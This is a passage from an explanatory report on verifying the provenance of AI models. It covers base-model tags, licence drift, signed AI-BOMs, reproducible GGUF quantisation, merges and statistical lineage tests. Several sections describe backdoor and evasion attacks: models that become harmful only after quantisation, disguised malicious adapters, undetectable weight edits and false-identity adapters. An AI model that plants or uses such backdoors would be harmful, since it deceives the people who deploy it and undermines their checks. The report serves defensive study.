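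Erfan and colleagues collected base-model information but did not include it in their field-by-field results. In an earlier count cited in *modelDNA*, more than 60% of models had no documented parent. Some of these models have no parent because their publishers trained them from scratch.

Cards sometimes name a parent in the text when the tag is missing. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) examined 2,055 cases in which the parent was known and the tags had been removed. A simple program that listed the model names in each card found the right parent in 54.3% of cases. In those cases, the parent was nearly always the first name on the list. A hub could use the same method to suggest a tag to the publisher, though someone would still need to confirm it.

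### Parents that nobody can identify

A tag meant to name a model's parent can fail to identify it. Stalnaker's *An Analysis of the Machine Learning Supply Chain on Hugging Face* examined 760,460 models collected in July 2024. In 16,477 cases, the publisher gave the base model's name without its owner. For example, "Roberta-base" most likely meant Facebook's popular model, but 39 other models had the same name. Stalnaker could not match another 2,501 references to any model, and 675 models were listed as their own parent.

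References also go out of date because publishers use names instead of permanent identifiers. Stalnaker found 596 models whose names had changed. If someone else has claimed an abandoned account name, as the Unit 42 researchers did, the tag might point to an attacker's model. A digest of the base weights, like the one in the adapter record above, would avoid this.

Stalnaker explains that mistakes of this kind last because a model runs equally well when its card names the wrong parent, so nobody is forced to notice. A program, by contrast, will not install or run if its list of required components is wrong. Adapters are a partial exception among models, since some software uses the name in an adapter's configuration file to load the base model.

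Long chains make the problem worse. Stalnaker traced 53,151 chains of models through their tags and found an average length of 6.2 models. In more than four-fifths of the chains, the owner of the last model owned none of the others. If each of five links had a 90% chance of being correct, independently of the rest, the whole chain would be correct only 59% of the time.

### Licences that change along the way

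Licences are a good test of whether information survives from one model to the next, because researchers can compare the parent's with the child's. Stalnaker compared 274,104 parent-child pairs and found that the licence information differed in 66,460 (24%). In nearly a third of these, the parent had a licence and the child listed none. Missing licences were restored later in the chain in only 15.9% of instances.

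Many licences allow people to release modified versions on other terms, so a model whose licence differs from its parent's is not necessarily in violation. More worryingly, Laufer and colleagues found that licences tend to become more permissive from parent models to their descendants, sometimes contrary to the parent's terms. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) found that 35.5% of transitions from a model to an application that uses it dropped restrictions in the model's licence.

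The same study found that only 20.7% of non-commercial licences carried over from dataset to model. It is harder to say how many of the other cases broke the rules, because courts are still deciding when training on copyrighted material needs permission. The law is more settled for applications that include a model.

A model labelled with a permissive licence may lack the text and notices that the licence requires. Licences such as MIT and Apache-2.0 require anyone who passes on a work to include the licence text and keep the copyright notices. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt and colleagues checked 4,077 models labelled with such licences. Only 4.2% included the full licence text, and 3.2% included both the text and a copyright notice. Among GitHub applications with the same kinds of licence, 74.2% included both. The models all had links to known datasets and working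 applications, so they were probably better documented than most.

Missing licence text seldom means the publisher objects to reuse, but Jewitt and colleagues argue that reuse may fall outside the licence if its conditions are not met. The clinic should therefore read the base model's own licence before relying on the adapter's label.

### Writing the record during training

A tool that writes an AI-BOM after training can only collect what the publisher has chosen to disclose. AIBoMGen, the system built by Vandendriessche and colleagues, runs the training itself and writes the record as it goes:

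1. A developer uploads the dataset, the starting model and the settings. The platform does not let the developer run any code of their own.
2. A worker machine trains the model in an isolated container and notes the software it used.
3. The worker hashes the inputs and outputs and lists their digests in a signed in-toto attestation.
4. The worker writes an AI-BOM in CycloneDX format that refers to the attestation, and signs it with the platform's key.
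5. Anyone with the platform's public key can check both records and compare the files with the digests.

The main improvement is that the platform, rather than the publisher, produces the statement. If a developer trained on one dataset and later presented another, the second dataset's digest would not match the record. The developer also cannot omit the record unless the platform has a flaw.

Writing the record took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds, whether the training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes. The tests used small jobs on one machine, and a large dataset would take longer to hash. At the CPU speed measured in *Sentry*, hashing a terabyte would take about 50 minutes, which is still short compared with weeks of training.

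However, the researcher could not have used AIBoMGen for the clinic's adapter. The prototype handles only models that use Google's TensorFlow library to classify data or predict numbers from tables and images. Any new training method has to be added to the platform's approved list, because arbitrary code could falsify the record. Vandendriessche and colleagues accept this restriction to keep the record trustworthy.

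The platform also does not evaluate the data. If the uploaded notes contained false drug doses, AIBoMGen would still record an accurate digest of the file. If the dataset were private, the clinic would see the digest but have no file to compare it with.

Users must trust whoever runs the platform and holds its single signing key. The paper suggests that a government consumer protection agency could support such a service. Other systems, such as Atlas, use trusted hardware to reduce the need to trust the operator. AIBoMGen covers only one training run at a time and cannot yet link its records into a full lineage. Even with an ideal record for the adapter, users would still depend on the base model's publisher for that model's history.

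### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires companies to document general-purpose models, meaning models that can do a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's *Article 53* page gives the rules as they stood on 27 July 2026. Apart from a policy on copyright, they call for three kinds of document:

| Document | Who receives it | Level of detail | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation | Authorities, on request | Training, testing and evaluation results | Usually exempt |
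| Information for companies building on the model | Those companies | Enough to understand its abilities and limits | Usually exempt |
| Summary of training content | The public | An overview of the main data sources | Required |

The technical documentation is the most detailed of the three, but the clinic has no right to see it. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XI* lists its minimum contents, which depend on the model's size and risk.

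To qualify for the exemptions, a publisher must use a free and open-source licence and make the weights and basic information about the model public. The exemptions do not cover models that pose a systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models. Open models still need the public summary, which all providers of general-purpose models must publish, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

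Slides from the AI Office (2025), the European Commission's body for supervising these models, describe the summary as comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed, partly to protect trade secrets. The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what publishers must fill in, including the types of data and their overall size. For text collected from the web, publishers must list the domains that supplied the most content, generally the top 10%, but they need not list individual pages or give digests. The clinic might learn that the base model's data included a certain medical website, but not whether it included a particular false article.

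People who modify a model have fewer duties. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, they generally count as providers of a new model only if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Suppose the base model was trained on 2 trillion tokens (pieces of text) and the adapter on 10 million. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the adapter took about 1/200,000 as much. The researcher would fall far below the threshold, and so would the quantiser, since quantisation involves little or no training. A modifier who exceeded the threshold would have to document only the modification, including any new training data.

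The AI Act does not require an AI-BOM. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require a bill of materials for many software products, but the bill need only list top-level components, and the Act sets no special fields for training data or base models. The G7 cybersecurity working group published a voluntary shared vision for AI-BOMs in 2025.

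## Quantised, merged and adapted copies

The clinic has to take the researcher's word for most of the adapter's record, but it may be able to check the quantiser's account, because quantising a model is a calculation that somebody else can repeat. In this check, called re-derivation, another person starts from the same 16-bit weights and follows the same steps. If they get the same 4-bit file, the quantiser's account of that file is true.

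### Where the base publisher's signature stops

The base model's publisher signs the digests of its own 16-bit files. Quantisation changes almost all of the weights, and a GGUF file also packs the tokenizer and chat template in with them, so no file in the clinic's copy matches the publisher's manifest. The signature remains valid only for the original files.

The quantiser's signature shows only who made the 4-bit copy, as Liu and Tsai point out. The signatures on the 16-bit and 4-bit files cover different bytes, and neither links one file to the other. To check that the 4-bit copy came from the 16-bit weights, someone has to repeat the quantisation and compare the result's digest with that of the published copy.

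The problem is smaller when the same party makes both files. IBM's *gguf* describes an automated process that converts the company's Granite models to GGUF and quantises them, so a user who already trusts IBM doesn't need to trust another party. The clinic could also download the signed 16-bit weights and quantise them itself, if it can handle the 14 GB download and a little extra work.

### Reproducible builds

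Software distributors have worked on a similar problem. A compiler turns the source code that programmers write into the program that people run. Anyone can read an open program's source code, but it is hard to tell whether the compiled program came from it.

The usual remedy is a reproducible build. *Definitions*, from the Reproducible Builds project, requires that anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions be able to make a bit-for-bit identical copy. OpenSSF's *Reproducible Build* adds that several independent parties can rebuild a program and agree on the correct result, which makes any different copy suspect. Their rebuilds would then expose an attack on the distributor's build machine.

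After about a decade of work, more than 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a widely used version of Linux, rebuild identically in continuous tests, according to figures Liu and Tsai cite. Many of the remaining differences in software come from details such as dates and folder names, which developers can remove. Reproducible Builds' *Making plans* recommends comparing bytes or digests because the method is easy to understand. If a comparison has to ignore part of the file, developers should document the exception and provide a script for it.

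### None of 198

Liu and Tsai asked how many popular quantised models a stranger could re-derive. In August 2026 they took the 200 GGUF repositories on Hugging Face with the most downloads in the previous 30 days. Two had no GGUF weights, which left 198 from 61 publishers. The researchers picked one file from each repository, preferably a common 4-bit type called Q4_K_M, and looked for four things:

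1. the full-precision weights that the quantiser started from;
2. the name and version of the quantising program;
3. the calibration file, if the quantiser used one;
4. the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and settings that turned the quantising program's source code into a working program.

They call the share of files that a third party can re-derive exactly the Independent Verifiability Rate (IVR):

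IVR = files a third party can re-derive bit for bit ÷ files examined

For the main count, Liu and Tsai counted a file only if all four inputs were on record, and none of the 198 files qualified. GGUF has no field for the build environment, so no file could have passed on its own metadata, and they also searched the model cards. Nineteen cards listed the release of llama.cpp, the usual quantising program, and 18 of those came from two publishers' standard templates. One card listed some of the build settings, but none listed the compiler, the processor type or the rounding setting that later proved important.

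The zero reflects missing records, and many of the files can probably be reproduced with some effort. In 148 repositories (74.7%), only the record of the version and environment was missing, if full-precision weights from the declared base model's repository are accepted. If each repository must itself contain a full-precision GGUF file, 111 (56.1%) offered both the weights and any calibration file.

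A verifier without a record can also try likely environments until one produces the published file. Liu and Tsai re-derived three of the 198 files this way, and nobody has measured how many more could be re-derived. For another 44 files, including plain 8-bit ones, Liu and Tsai did not establish that the environment affects the output at all.

### Seven files out of eight

To find out what was missing, Liu and Tsai tried to re-derive files from four repositories published by bartowski, one of the accounts that quantised the DeepSeek model mentioned earlier. These repositories include more information than most. Each has the full-precision file, the calibration file and a card listing the llama.cpp release.

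The researchers took one 4-bit and one 8-bit file from each repository and compared them tensor by tensor. They ignored the file's metadata, because the program writes the location of the calibration file on the user's own disk there. These are the results on an x86 processor, the type in most PCs and servers:

| File | Tensors in the file | Matches using the card | Matches after adding the recipe |
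|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, 4-bit | 335 | 260 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, 4-bit | 335 | 260 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, 4-bit | 441 | 341 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 4-bit | 339 | 170 | 170 (standard recipe) |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B, 8-bit | 335 | 299 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B, 8-bit | 335 | 299 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, 8-bit | 441 | 393 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, 8-bit | 339 | 339 | 339 (standard recipe) |

The recipe lists how many bits each tensor gets. The label Q4_K_M refers to a standard recipe in which some tensors get more than four bits. For the Qwen3.5 models, bartowski changed the recipe, keeping some tensors at 32 bits and storing others at about five, six or eight, but the model card still gave only the label. Anyone can copy the actual recipe from the header of the finished file. For the smallest model, the copied recipes reproduced all 23 published versions, while the standard recipes reproduced none.

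The same thing happened with a model from a different developer. Bartowski's 4-bit copy of an IBM Granite model matched in 263 of 363 tensors with the standard plan and in all 363 with the plan actually used.

The one failure among the eight came from an older release of llama.cpp, which adapted its quantising code to the processor of the machine that compiled it. Liu and Tsai tried six combinations of processor, compiler and setting without finding the right one. A genuine file can therefore fail the check because nobody recorded how its maker compiled llama.cpp.

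All these files came from one unusually open publisher, so seven out of eight can't be taken as an estimate for the whole hub. For one further model, the researchers repeated the step before quantisation, in which bartowski had converted the developer's original safetensors files to a 16-bit GGUF file. Their 16-bit file matched exactly, but the model's 4-bit file did not match, and it too came from the older release.

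### How rounding changes the stored weights

On an ARM processor, the type in phones and recent Macs, the recipe was not enough to reproduce a copy exactly. With ordinary settings, only 193 of the 335 tensors in the 4-bit copy of the smallest model matched. The rest differed because of how computers round numbers.

A computer keeps a limited number of digits for each number, so when it works out a × b + c, it can round after the multiplication and again after the addition. Many processors can also do both in one operation and round once at the end. Some compilers choose this faster method automatically, which programmers call floating-point contraction.

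Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates a × b + c, where a = 1.23, b = 4.56 and c = −5.60. The exact product is 5.6088. If the computer rounds both the product and the sum, it gets 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01. If it rounds only the sum, it gets 5.6088 − 5.60 = 0.0088.

The quantising program does many such sums as it tries several scales for each block of weights and keeps the one with the smallest error. When two scales are almost equally good, a tiny rounding difference can decide between them, and a different scale can change the whole numbers that the file stores. With a scale of 0.0200, a weight of 0.0501 gives 2.505, which the program stores as 3 and later reads back as 0.06. With a scale of 0.0201, the same weight gives 2.49, which it stores as 2 and reads back as 0.0402.

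Most real changes are much smaller than this one. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Liu and Tsai found that contraction changed 0.22% of the weights in the 4-bit file, typically by 1.4% of the standard deviation of the weights in the same tensor. Such changes should hardly affect the model, but they change the file's digest.

With default compiler settings, the ARM and x86 programs produced different files for three of the four quantisation types tested. The files matched for the fourth, an 8-bit type that involves no search for scales. With contraction turned off using the compiler setting -ffp-contract=off, the files matched for all four types.

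The default has caused trouble elsewhere too. *Resolve #883*, a change to software maintained by the mobile standards body 3GPP, reports that Apple's compiler began contracting by default in version 14. The software's output then stopped matching exactly, and its programmers fixed this with the same setting.

The setting does not remove every difference between processors. In the trial with bartowski's files, two 8-bit copies still failed on ARM because one tensor in each contained blocks of zeros that the two processor types store as different bytes, although the values are equal. The ARM computer therefore re-derived five of the eight files.

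### The calibration file and the cost of the fix

Many quantisers first run the model on sample text to find out which weights matter most. They save the results in a calibration file, which llama.cpp users call an importance matrix or imatrix. The quantisation program then gives priority to keeping those weights accurate. In Liu and Tsai's sample, 62 of the 198 files contained metadata showing that the quantiser had used a calibration file.

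The quantiser has to publish the calibration file itself and record its digest, because others may be unable to reproduce the file exactly from the sample text. Liu and Tsai tried to do so for the smallest Qwen3.5 model, using the same text, weights and release of llama.cpp. None of the 186 entries in their calibration file had exactly the same values as the published one, although the typical difference was only about 0.0055%. When they quantised the model with their own file, 141 of 335 tensors changed. The digest shows which file the quantiser used, but a dishonest quantiser could still have chosen one that distorts the model.

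Turning contraction off barely affects quality. Liu and Tsai found that it raised perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better), from 10.744 to 10.750. This 0.06% increase is too small to distinguish from no change. They tested only one model of 1.5 billion parameters, with one quantisation type and one collection of text. In July 2026 a programmer proposed making this setting standard in llama.cpp, and the proposal was still open in September.

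Liu and Tsai suggest that, with the setting on, the quantiser sign a manifest of everything that went into the copy: the digest of the 16-bit weights, the recipe, the calibration file, the build environment, and the tokenizer and chat template. Independent rebuilders would then repeat the work and post signed results in a transparency log, so the clinic would only have to look them up. If there is only one correct output, one honest rebuilder is enough to expose a false copy.

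This works for llama.cpp's quantisation, which runs on ordinary processors. Methods that quantise on a GPU may not give repeatable results, so for those the quantiser could run an approved program in a trusted execution environment (TEE) instead.

### Why a near match is not enough

A verifier could try to avoid these difficulties by accepting any copy close to its own. Liu and Tsai tested this idea by changing random weights in the 4-bit file, each by the smallest step the format allows. A typical change was about 20 times larger than a rounding difference between untampered copies. A statistical test could detect the tampering once it affected 0.02% to 0.2% of the weights, depending on how much the verifier knew about the original environment.

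That leaves a lot of room for an attacker. In the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 0.2% is about two million weights, and an attacker who chooses the weights carefully needs to change far fewer. Liu and Tsai changed a model's next word in two of three prompts with edits that were too small for the test to detect, though an exact comparison would have caught all of them.

### Checking only part of the file

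Another shortcut is to re-derive a random sample of the file. Suppose it has N blocks, an attacker has altered m of them, and the verifier opens k. The verifier misses the attack only if all k blocks come from the N − m unaltered ones, so the chance of catching it is

P = 1 − C(N − m, k)/C(N, k)

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k blocks from N. Each opened block has a chance of m/N of being an altered one, so the chance of missing them all is at most about e^(−km/N). To bring that down to 5%, the verifier needs k to be about 3N/m. The work therefore grows in proportion to N/m, and the fewer blocks an attacker changes, the more the verifier must open.

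A model with 7 billion parameters, like the clinic's, has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights:

| Altered blocks | Blocks to open for a 95% chance of catching one |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 8,100 |
| 100 | About 810,000 |
| 1 | About 25.7 million |

Liu and Tsai work through the case of 100 altered blocks. The verifier needs a proof that each opened block belongs to the published file. With a Merkle tree, each proof takes 25 hashes, or 800 bytes, and the proofs total up to 0.65 GB. The verifier must also know that the matching 16-bit weights are genuine. If the base publisher signed one ordinary digest for the whole file, the verifier has to download all 14 GB to check it, and might as well quantise the entire model.

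### Can a merge be repeated?

A merge combines adapters or whole models into a single set of weights. In the simplest case, a publisher permanently adds one adapter to its base model, using W' = W + (α/r)BA. Hugging Face's *PEFT checkpoint format* explains that this can help users who can't get the base model separately. The merged model is as large as a full model, and the PEFT library cannot separate the adapter from the base again.

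Nothing in that formula is random, so anyone with the base, the adapter and its settings can repeat the calculation. When a publisher merges several adapters, the result also depends on how the program combines their changes. *Audit Before You Merge* (Aharon, Glazer and Aharon, 2026) compares five methods. The table applies each to a single weight that one adapter would raise by 0.04 and another would lower by 0.01.

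| Method | What it does | Change to the weight | Extra information needed to repeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | Adds the changes | +0.03 | None |
| Task arithmetic | Multiplies each change by a constant, here 0.5, before adding | +0.015 | The constant |
| MagMax | Keeps the larger change | +0.04 | None |
| TIES | Removes each adapter's smallest changes, then settles conflicts between increases and decreases | +0.04 if both changes survive | The share removed |
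| DARE | Removes changes at random, here half of them, and enlarges the rest | 0, +0.08, −0.02 or +0.06 | The share removed, the random number generator and its seed |

DARE is repeatable only if the publisher records the seed, the number that starts the random number generator. Without the seed, someone who followed every other step would get a different model.

Even a fixed rule may not give identical bytes on every machine, because multiplying B by A means adding many products, and the order of addition can change the rounding. A useful record of a merge would therefore also include the software version, the number format and the type of processor. There seems to be no survey like Liu and Tsai's for merged models, so it is unclear how many a third party could reproduce.

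### Which base does the adapter belong to?

The clinic's software identifies the base model an adapter needs from the adapter's configuration file. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* explains that the loader reads the base_model_name_or_path field, fetches that model and applies the adapter to it. As the field's name suggests, it holds either a repository name or a folder path, and that folder may exist only on the researcher's own computer.

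The adapter format has a separate field for the base model's revision, but it is empty in both examples in Hugging Face's guide to the format. Neither example has a field for a digest, and the guide's minimum configuration leaves out the base model. If the base model's publisher updates its repository, or someone else takes over the name, the same adapter may load on top of different weights.

Mismatches seem to be common. Aharon and colleagues checked 80 public adapters chosen at random. They required the base model's name to match exactly and the adapter to make more than a negligible change to the weights. Only six passed. Of the adapters that loaded, 66% failed the base-model check. Comparing names is a crude test. It could reject an adapter made with a renamed copy of the right model, and it would accept one whose configuration named the wrong base.

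An adapter trained on a different base model can damage a merged model without causing an error. One adapter listed for Llama 3.1 had been trained on Llama 3, whose weight matrices have the same shapes. When the researchers included it in a plain sum with other adapters, the merged model's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell by 21.7 percentage points. Without this and the other faulty adapters, the score fell by 9.2 points, and almost all the difference was due to the adapter with the wrong base.

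*Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* argues that checks on adapters need to preserve a cryptographic link to the base. The signed adapter record described earlier would provide this link by listing the digests of both the adapter and the base weights. The clinic's software would then have to check the base it was about to load against the listed base digest, which the standard loader is not described as doing.

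A strict comparison would also reject the clinic's own setup, because the researcher trained the adapter on the 16-bit weights W and the clinic runs the 4-bit copy W₄, which has a different digest. Re-derivation could solve this problem. If the adapter's signed record contains the digest of W, and independent rebuilders confirm that W₄ came from W, the clinic knows that its 4-bit file is a genuine copy of the right base.

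### A faithful copy of a harmful original

A copy made in good faith can still behave badly. *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) showed that an attacker can prepare a full-precision model that seems harmless in tests but becomes harmful when someone else quantises it to GGUF in the normal way. The paper demonstrated this on three language models and nine GGUF types. The gap between the full-precision and quantised versions was 88.7% for writing insecure code, 85.0% for inserting content of the attacker's choice and 30.1% for refusing harmless requests.

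Re-derivation cannot detect this, because the quantiser did nothing wrong and every honest rebuilder would get the same harmful file. The signatures would also be valid. Re-derivation would still help investigators afterwards by clearing the quantiser and pointing them towards the full-precision model.

The attack may not be easy to carry out. In a preliminary run, Liu and Tsai tried the published code on a model of 0.5 billion parameters and did not get a working attack. Later research suggests that other kinds of model and quantisation are also vulnerable. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026), altered translation models never confused friend and foe in 16-bit tests but did so in up to 85.02% of cases after quantisation. The effect varied with the quantisation method and the model's design, so one safe 4-bit copy does not show that another will be safe.

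*Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) and *ReQOR* (2026) propose ways to repair such models. A repair that changes how the program rounds the weights also changes the file's digest, so the repaired copy would no longer match one re-derived without the repair. Its publisher would have to record the repair as another step that others could repeat.

Adapters can cause the same problem even when the base model is sound. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments Only Requires a Disguised Adapter* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that a malicious adapter can pass tests on the full-precision base and then make harmful decisions on a quantised one. The researcher in the clinic's case tested the adapter only on 16-bit weights, so those tests would not rule this out. The clinic needs to test the adapter with the exact 4-bit file it will run, and test again if it switches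 to another quantised copy.

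## Finding a model's ancestry from its weights and outputs

Re-derivation starts from the weights the publisher names, but a dishonest publisher may name none or the wrong ones. A company could fine-tune somebody else's model, rename it and claim to have trained it from scratch, perhaps to avoid the original licence. The base-model tag wouldn't expose this, because the company fills it in. Statistical tests can still compare the suspect model with its possible parents, using the weights if they are public and the model's answers if they are not.

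Most of these tests start with a null hypothesis, usually that the two models are unrelated, and compute a p-value, which is the probability of a match at least this close if that hypothesis were true. A very small p-value is strong evidence that the models are related, but a large one does not prove they are independent, because the test may have missed the connection.

### Why a fine-tuned model stays close to its parent

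A model's weight matrices start as random numbers, which training adjusts in many small steps. Two companies that start from different random numbers end up with different weights, even if they use the same design and data. Someone who fine-tunes an existing model starts from its trained weights and usually takes far fewer steps, so most weights hardly change.

Take a tiny layer with three hidden units, the intermediate values that a layer calculates. Each unit has its own row of weights:

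| Hidden unit | Parent | Fine-tuned copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90, 0.20 | 0.88, 0.25 |
| 2 | −0.30, 0.80 | −0.35, 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.50, −0.60 | 0.52, −0.57 |

The simplest way to compare the two matrices is to subtract one from the other, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. The result is the distance between the matrices, which here is √0.0071, or about 0.08.

Now suppose the copier lists the hidden units in the order 3, 1, 2 and rearranges the next matrix to match. The model still gives the same answers, because the order of its hidden units doesn't affect them. But the comparison now subtracts each unit from a different one, such as unit 3 from unit 1, and the distance jumps to about 2.25. Anyone who relied on that distance would conclude that the models were unrelated.

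### Matching the hidden units

It is safer to compare every unit with every other. Cosine similarity is 1 when two rows of weights point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For the copy in its original order, it gives:

| | Copy, unit 1 | Copy, unit 2 | Copy, unit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent, unit 1 | 1.00 | −0.20 | 0.50 |
| Parent, unit 2 | −0.08 | 1.00 | −0.93 |
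| Parent, unit 3 | 0.41 | −0.96 | 1.00 |

Each unit in the parent model is most similar to the unit with the same number in the copy. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes a test based on this, which requires both sets of weights. The test pairs up the units by similarity and measures how well the pairing agrees with the original order. Training treats all hidden units alike, so the pairing should be random in unrelated models. Three units would line up by chance one time in six, and ten units one time in 3,628,800. Real layers have thousands of units, and the test combines the results from all the layers.

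Zhu and colleagues ran the test on 21 models that share the Llama-7B architecture, which make 210 pairs. The p-values were practically zero for all 69 related pairs. One of the related models, Llemma, had been trained on another 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 itself. For the other 141 pairs, the p-values were spread between 0 and 1, as expected for unrelated models. The researchers also trained two models on the same data from different random starting points, and the test did not classify them as related.

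The user sets the rate of false matches by choosing a p-value threshold. At the common threshold of 0.05, a hub that compared one upload with 1,000 unrelated models would expect about 50 false matches. It could avoid nearly all of them by requiring a p-value below one in a billion, and the related pairs would still easily pass.

A copier who shuffles the hidden units defeats this first test too, because the pairing no longer follows the original order. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second test. Many language models have layers in which two matrices process the same input and the layer multiplies their results. A copier who reorders the rows of one matrix has to reorder the other in the same way, or the model's answers will change. The second test pairs up the units separately for each matrix and checks whether the two pairings agree. In a shuffled copy, both might show the order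 3, 1, 2, for example, while in unrelated models they are two different random orders.

This test also separated all the related pairs from the unrelated ones, and it still worked after the researchers retrained any one of a model's 32 feed-forward layers from scratch. It can also compare models of different sizes, and it identified which layers of Llama 3.1-8B Meta had kept when cutting that model down to make Llama 3.2-3B. However, its output has been shown to behave like a p-value only in experiments, and no proof guarantees the false-accusation rate.

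The clinic could use such a test to check whether its 4-bit file descends from the named base model, even if the quantiser kept no record of the build. Rounding may weaken the evidence, since *Who Built This Model?* (2026) reports that one of its similarity measures stayed high after 8-bit quantisation but fell after 4-bit. A match would also prove much less than re-derivation does, because a tampered copy also descends from the original.

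### When only the answers are available

A company that runs a model as an online service does not have to show anyone the weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, need only the ability to send it prompts. They send the same random prompts to the suspect and the possible parent, and count how often both choose the same next token:

agreement = prompts with the same next token ÷ prompts sent

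Unrelated models also agree fairly often, so the researchers measure the suspect's agreement with control models that are certainly not its ancestors. For each control, the null hypothesis is that the suspect agrees with the possible parent no more often than with that control. The researchers identify a model as the parent only if they can reject the null hypothesis for every control.

Suppose the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 420 of 1,000 prompts, and with the closest control on 350. The standard error of the difference is about 2.2 percentage points, so the 7-point gap is 3.2 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.00065. With ten controls, the gap would still be statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests.

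Nikolić and colleagues tried the method on two collections from Hugging Face. Precision is the share of the named parents that were correct, and recall is the share of derived models that the test caught:

| Prompts per model | Precision, 1–4 billion parameters | Recall | Precision, under 1 billion | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | 81% | 95% | 56% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 86% | 94% | 68% |
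| 2,000 | 98% | 89% | 92% | 77% |

Using more prompts caught more derived models but also led to more false accusations, because the test began to detect small similarities that were real but had other causes, such as shared training data. Among the smaller models, about one accusation in twelve was wrong at 2,000 prompts. When the investigators named a single suspected parent in advance, close to 100% of accusations were correct.

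The choice of controls matters even more. With only four randomly chosen controls, precision fell to 55% for the larger models and below 10% for the smaller ones. Nikolić and colleagues warn that two independent medical models may give very similar answers, so if the clinic suspected that someone had copied its medical model, it would need other medical models as controls.

These results also assume that the suspect model's publisher is not trying to fool the test. *Stemma* (2026), a newer test of the same general kind, makes the same assumption, which may be reasonable for a careless publisher but not for a dishonest one. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) describes an attack that uses small adapters to give a model a false identity. The attack got past four tests on three model families and left the models useful, although the researchers did not try it on the largest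 models.

### Evidence from the order of the training data

Similar answers can be misleading evidence of a model's ancestry, even without deliberate deception. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, found that two independently trained models can behave more alike than a model and its derivative. They instead look for traces of the order in which the parent model was trained on its data.

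Language models remember recent training text slightly better than older text. Publishers normally shuffle the data before training, so the order is random and a separate training run would not share it. The test has four steps:

1. The base model's publisher picks a random sample of training texts and notes when the model saw each one.
2. The publisher measures how probable the suspect model finds each text.
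3. It divides these probabilities by those from an unrelated reference model, because some texts are easy for any model to predict.
4. It calculates the rank correlation between the results and the order of training.

The null hypothesis is that the suspect model is independent of the publisher's training run, so any correlation would be due to chance. Real correlations are small, between about 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many texts. The strength of the evidence, measured in standard errors from zero, is roughly the correlation times the square root of the number of texts. A correlation of 0.01 over 10,000 texts is one standard error from zero, which is very weak evidence. Over a million texts, the same correlation is ten standard errors from zero, and the p-value is about 10⁻²³.

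Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 models derived from Pythia and OLMo, two families whose developers released their training data. The p-value was around 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases. Three of the models with the weakest evidence had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, so the fine-tuning that hid their origin had also damaged them. The test also suggested that Pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model researchers often use, had learned from the version of its dataset that still contained duplicates, contrary to its documentation.

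Few publishers release their training data, so the clinic usually could not run this test itself. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a publisher could reveal the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles. An outsider would still need to know that the order was genuine. A dishonest accuser could sort the texts by the probability a rival's model assigns to them and present the result as the training order. Publishing a signed digest of the order before the rival's model appears would rule that out.

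A related test needs only text generated by the suspect model. One version required several hundred thousand tokens, even when the suspect was an unmodified copy. Another worked with a few hundred, but the publisher had to repeat the last part of its model's training several times on reshuffled data.

### Recovering a family tree

A hub would often want to place a model in a whole family rather than compare it with one suspected parent. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) does this from the weights alone. The method measures the distance between every pair of models, groups the close ones into families, and finds the set of parent-child links with the smallest total distance.

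Distance can't show which of two models came first, so the researchers also use kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values a set of numbers contains. It is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. If five weights are 1 and five are −1, the kurtosis is 1. If one of the 1s becomes 3 and one of the −1s becomes −3, it rises to about 2.5. In their experiments, kurtosis rose during general training and fell during fine-tuning for a particular task, so if one model was fine-tuned from the other, the model with the higher kurtosis is probably the parent.

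LoRA adapters leave an even clearer trace. If someone merges a rank-16 adapter into a base model, the difference between the old and new weight matrices has a rank of at most 16. The difference between two unrelated 4,096 by 4,096 matrices would normally have a rank of 4,096. Rounding adds a little noise, so the method counts only singular values above a threshold.

The researchers built four test collections, each with 105 image models in five families. A link counted as correct only if the method found both the right parent and the right direction:

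| How the models were fine-tuned | Correct links |
|---|---|
| Adapters of different ranks | 100% |
| Adapters of the same rank | 96% |
| All weights | 94% |
| A mixture of adapters and full fine-tuning | 83% |

The paper's text gives 90% for the mixture, which is the figure its table gives for each separate family. In a deeper tree of 121 models, 79% of links were correct. The method also found all but one of the links among five versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion.

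The researchers got these results after telling the program how many families to look for and whether each model had gone through general training or fine-tuning. They left merged models, which have two parents, for later work. Comparing every pair among three million models would take about 4.5 trillion comparisons, although a hub could skip pairs with different designs. The method relies on plain distances between weights, so a copier could probably defeat it by shuffling the hidden units.

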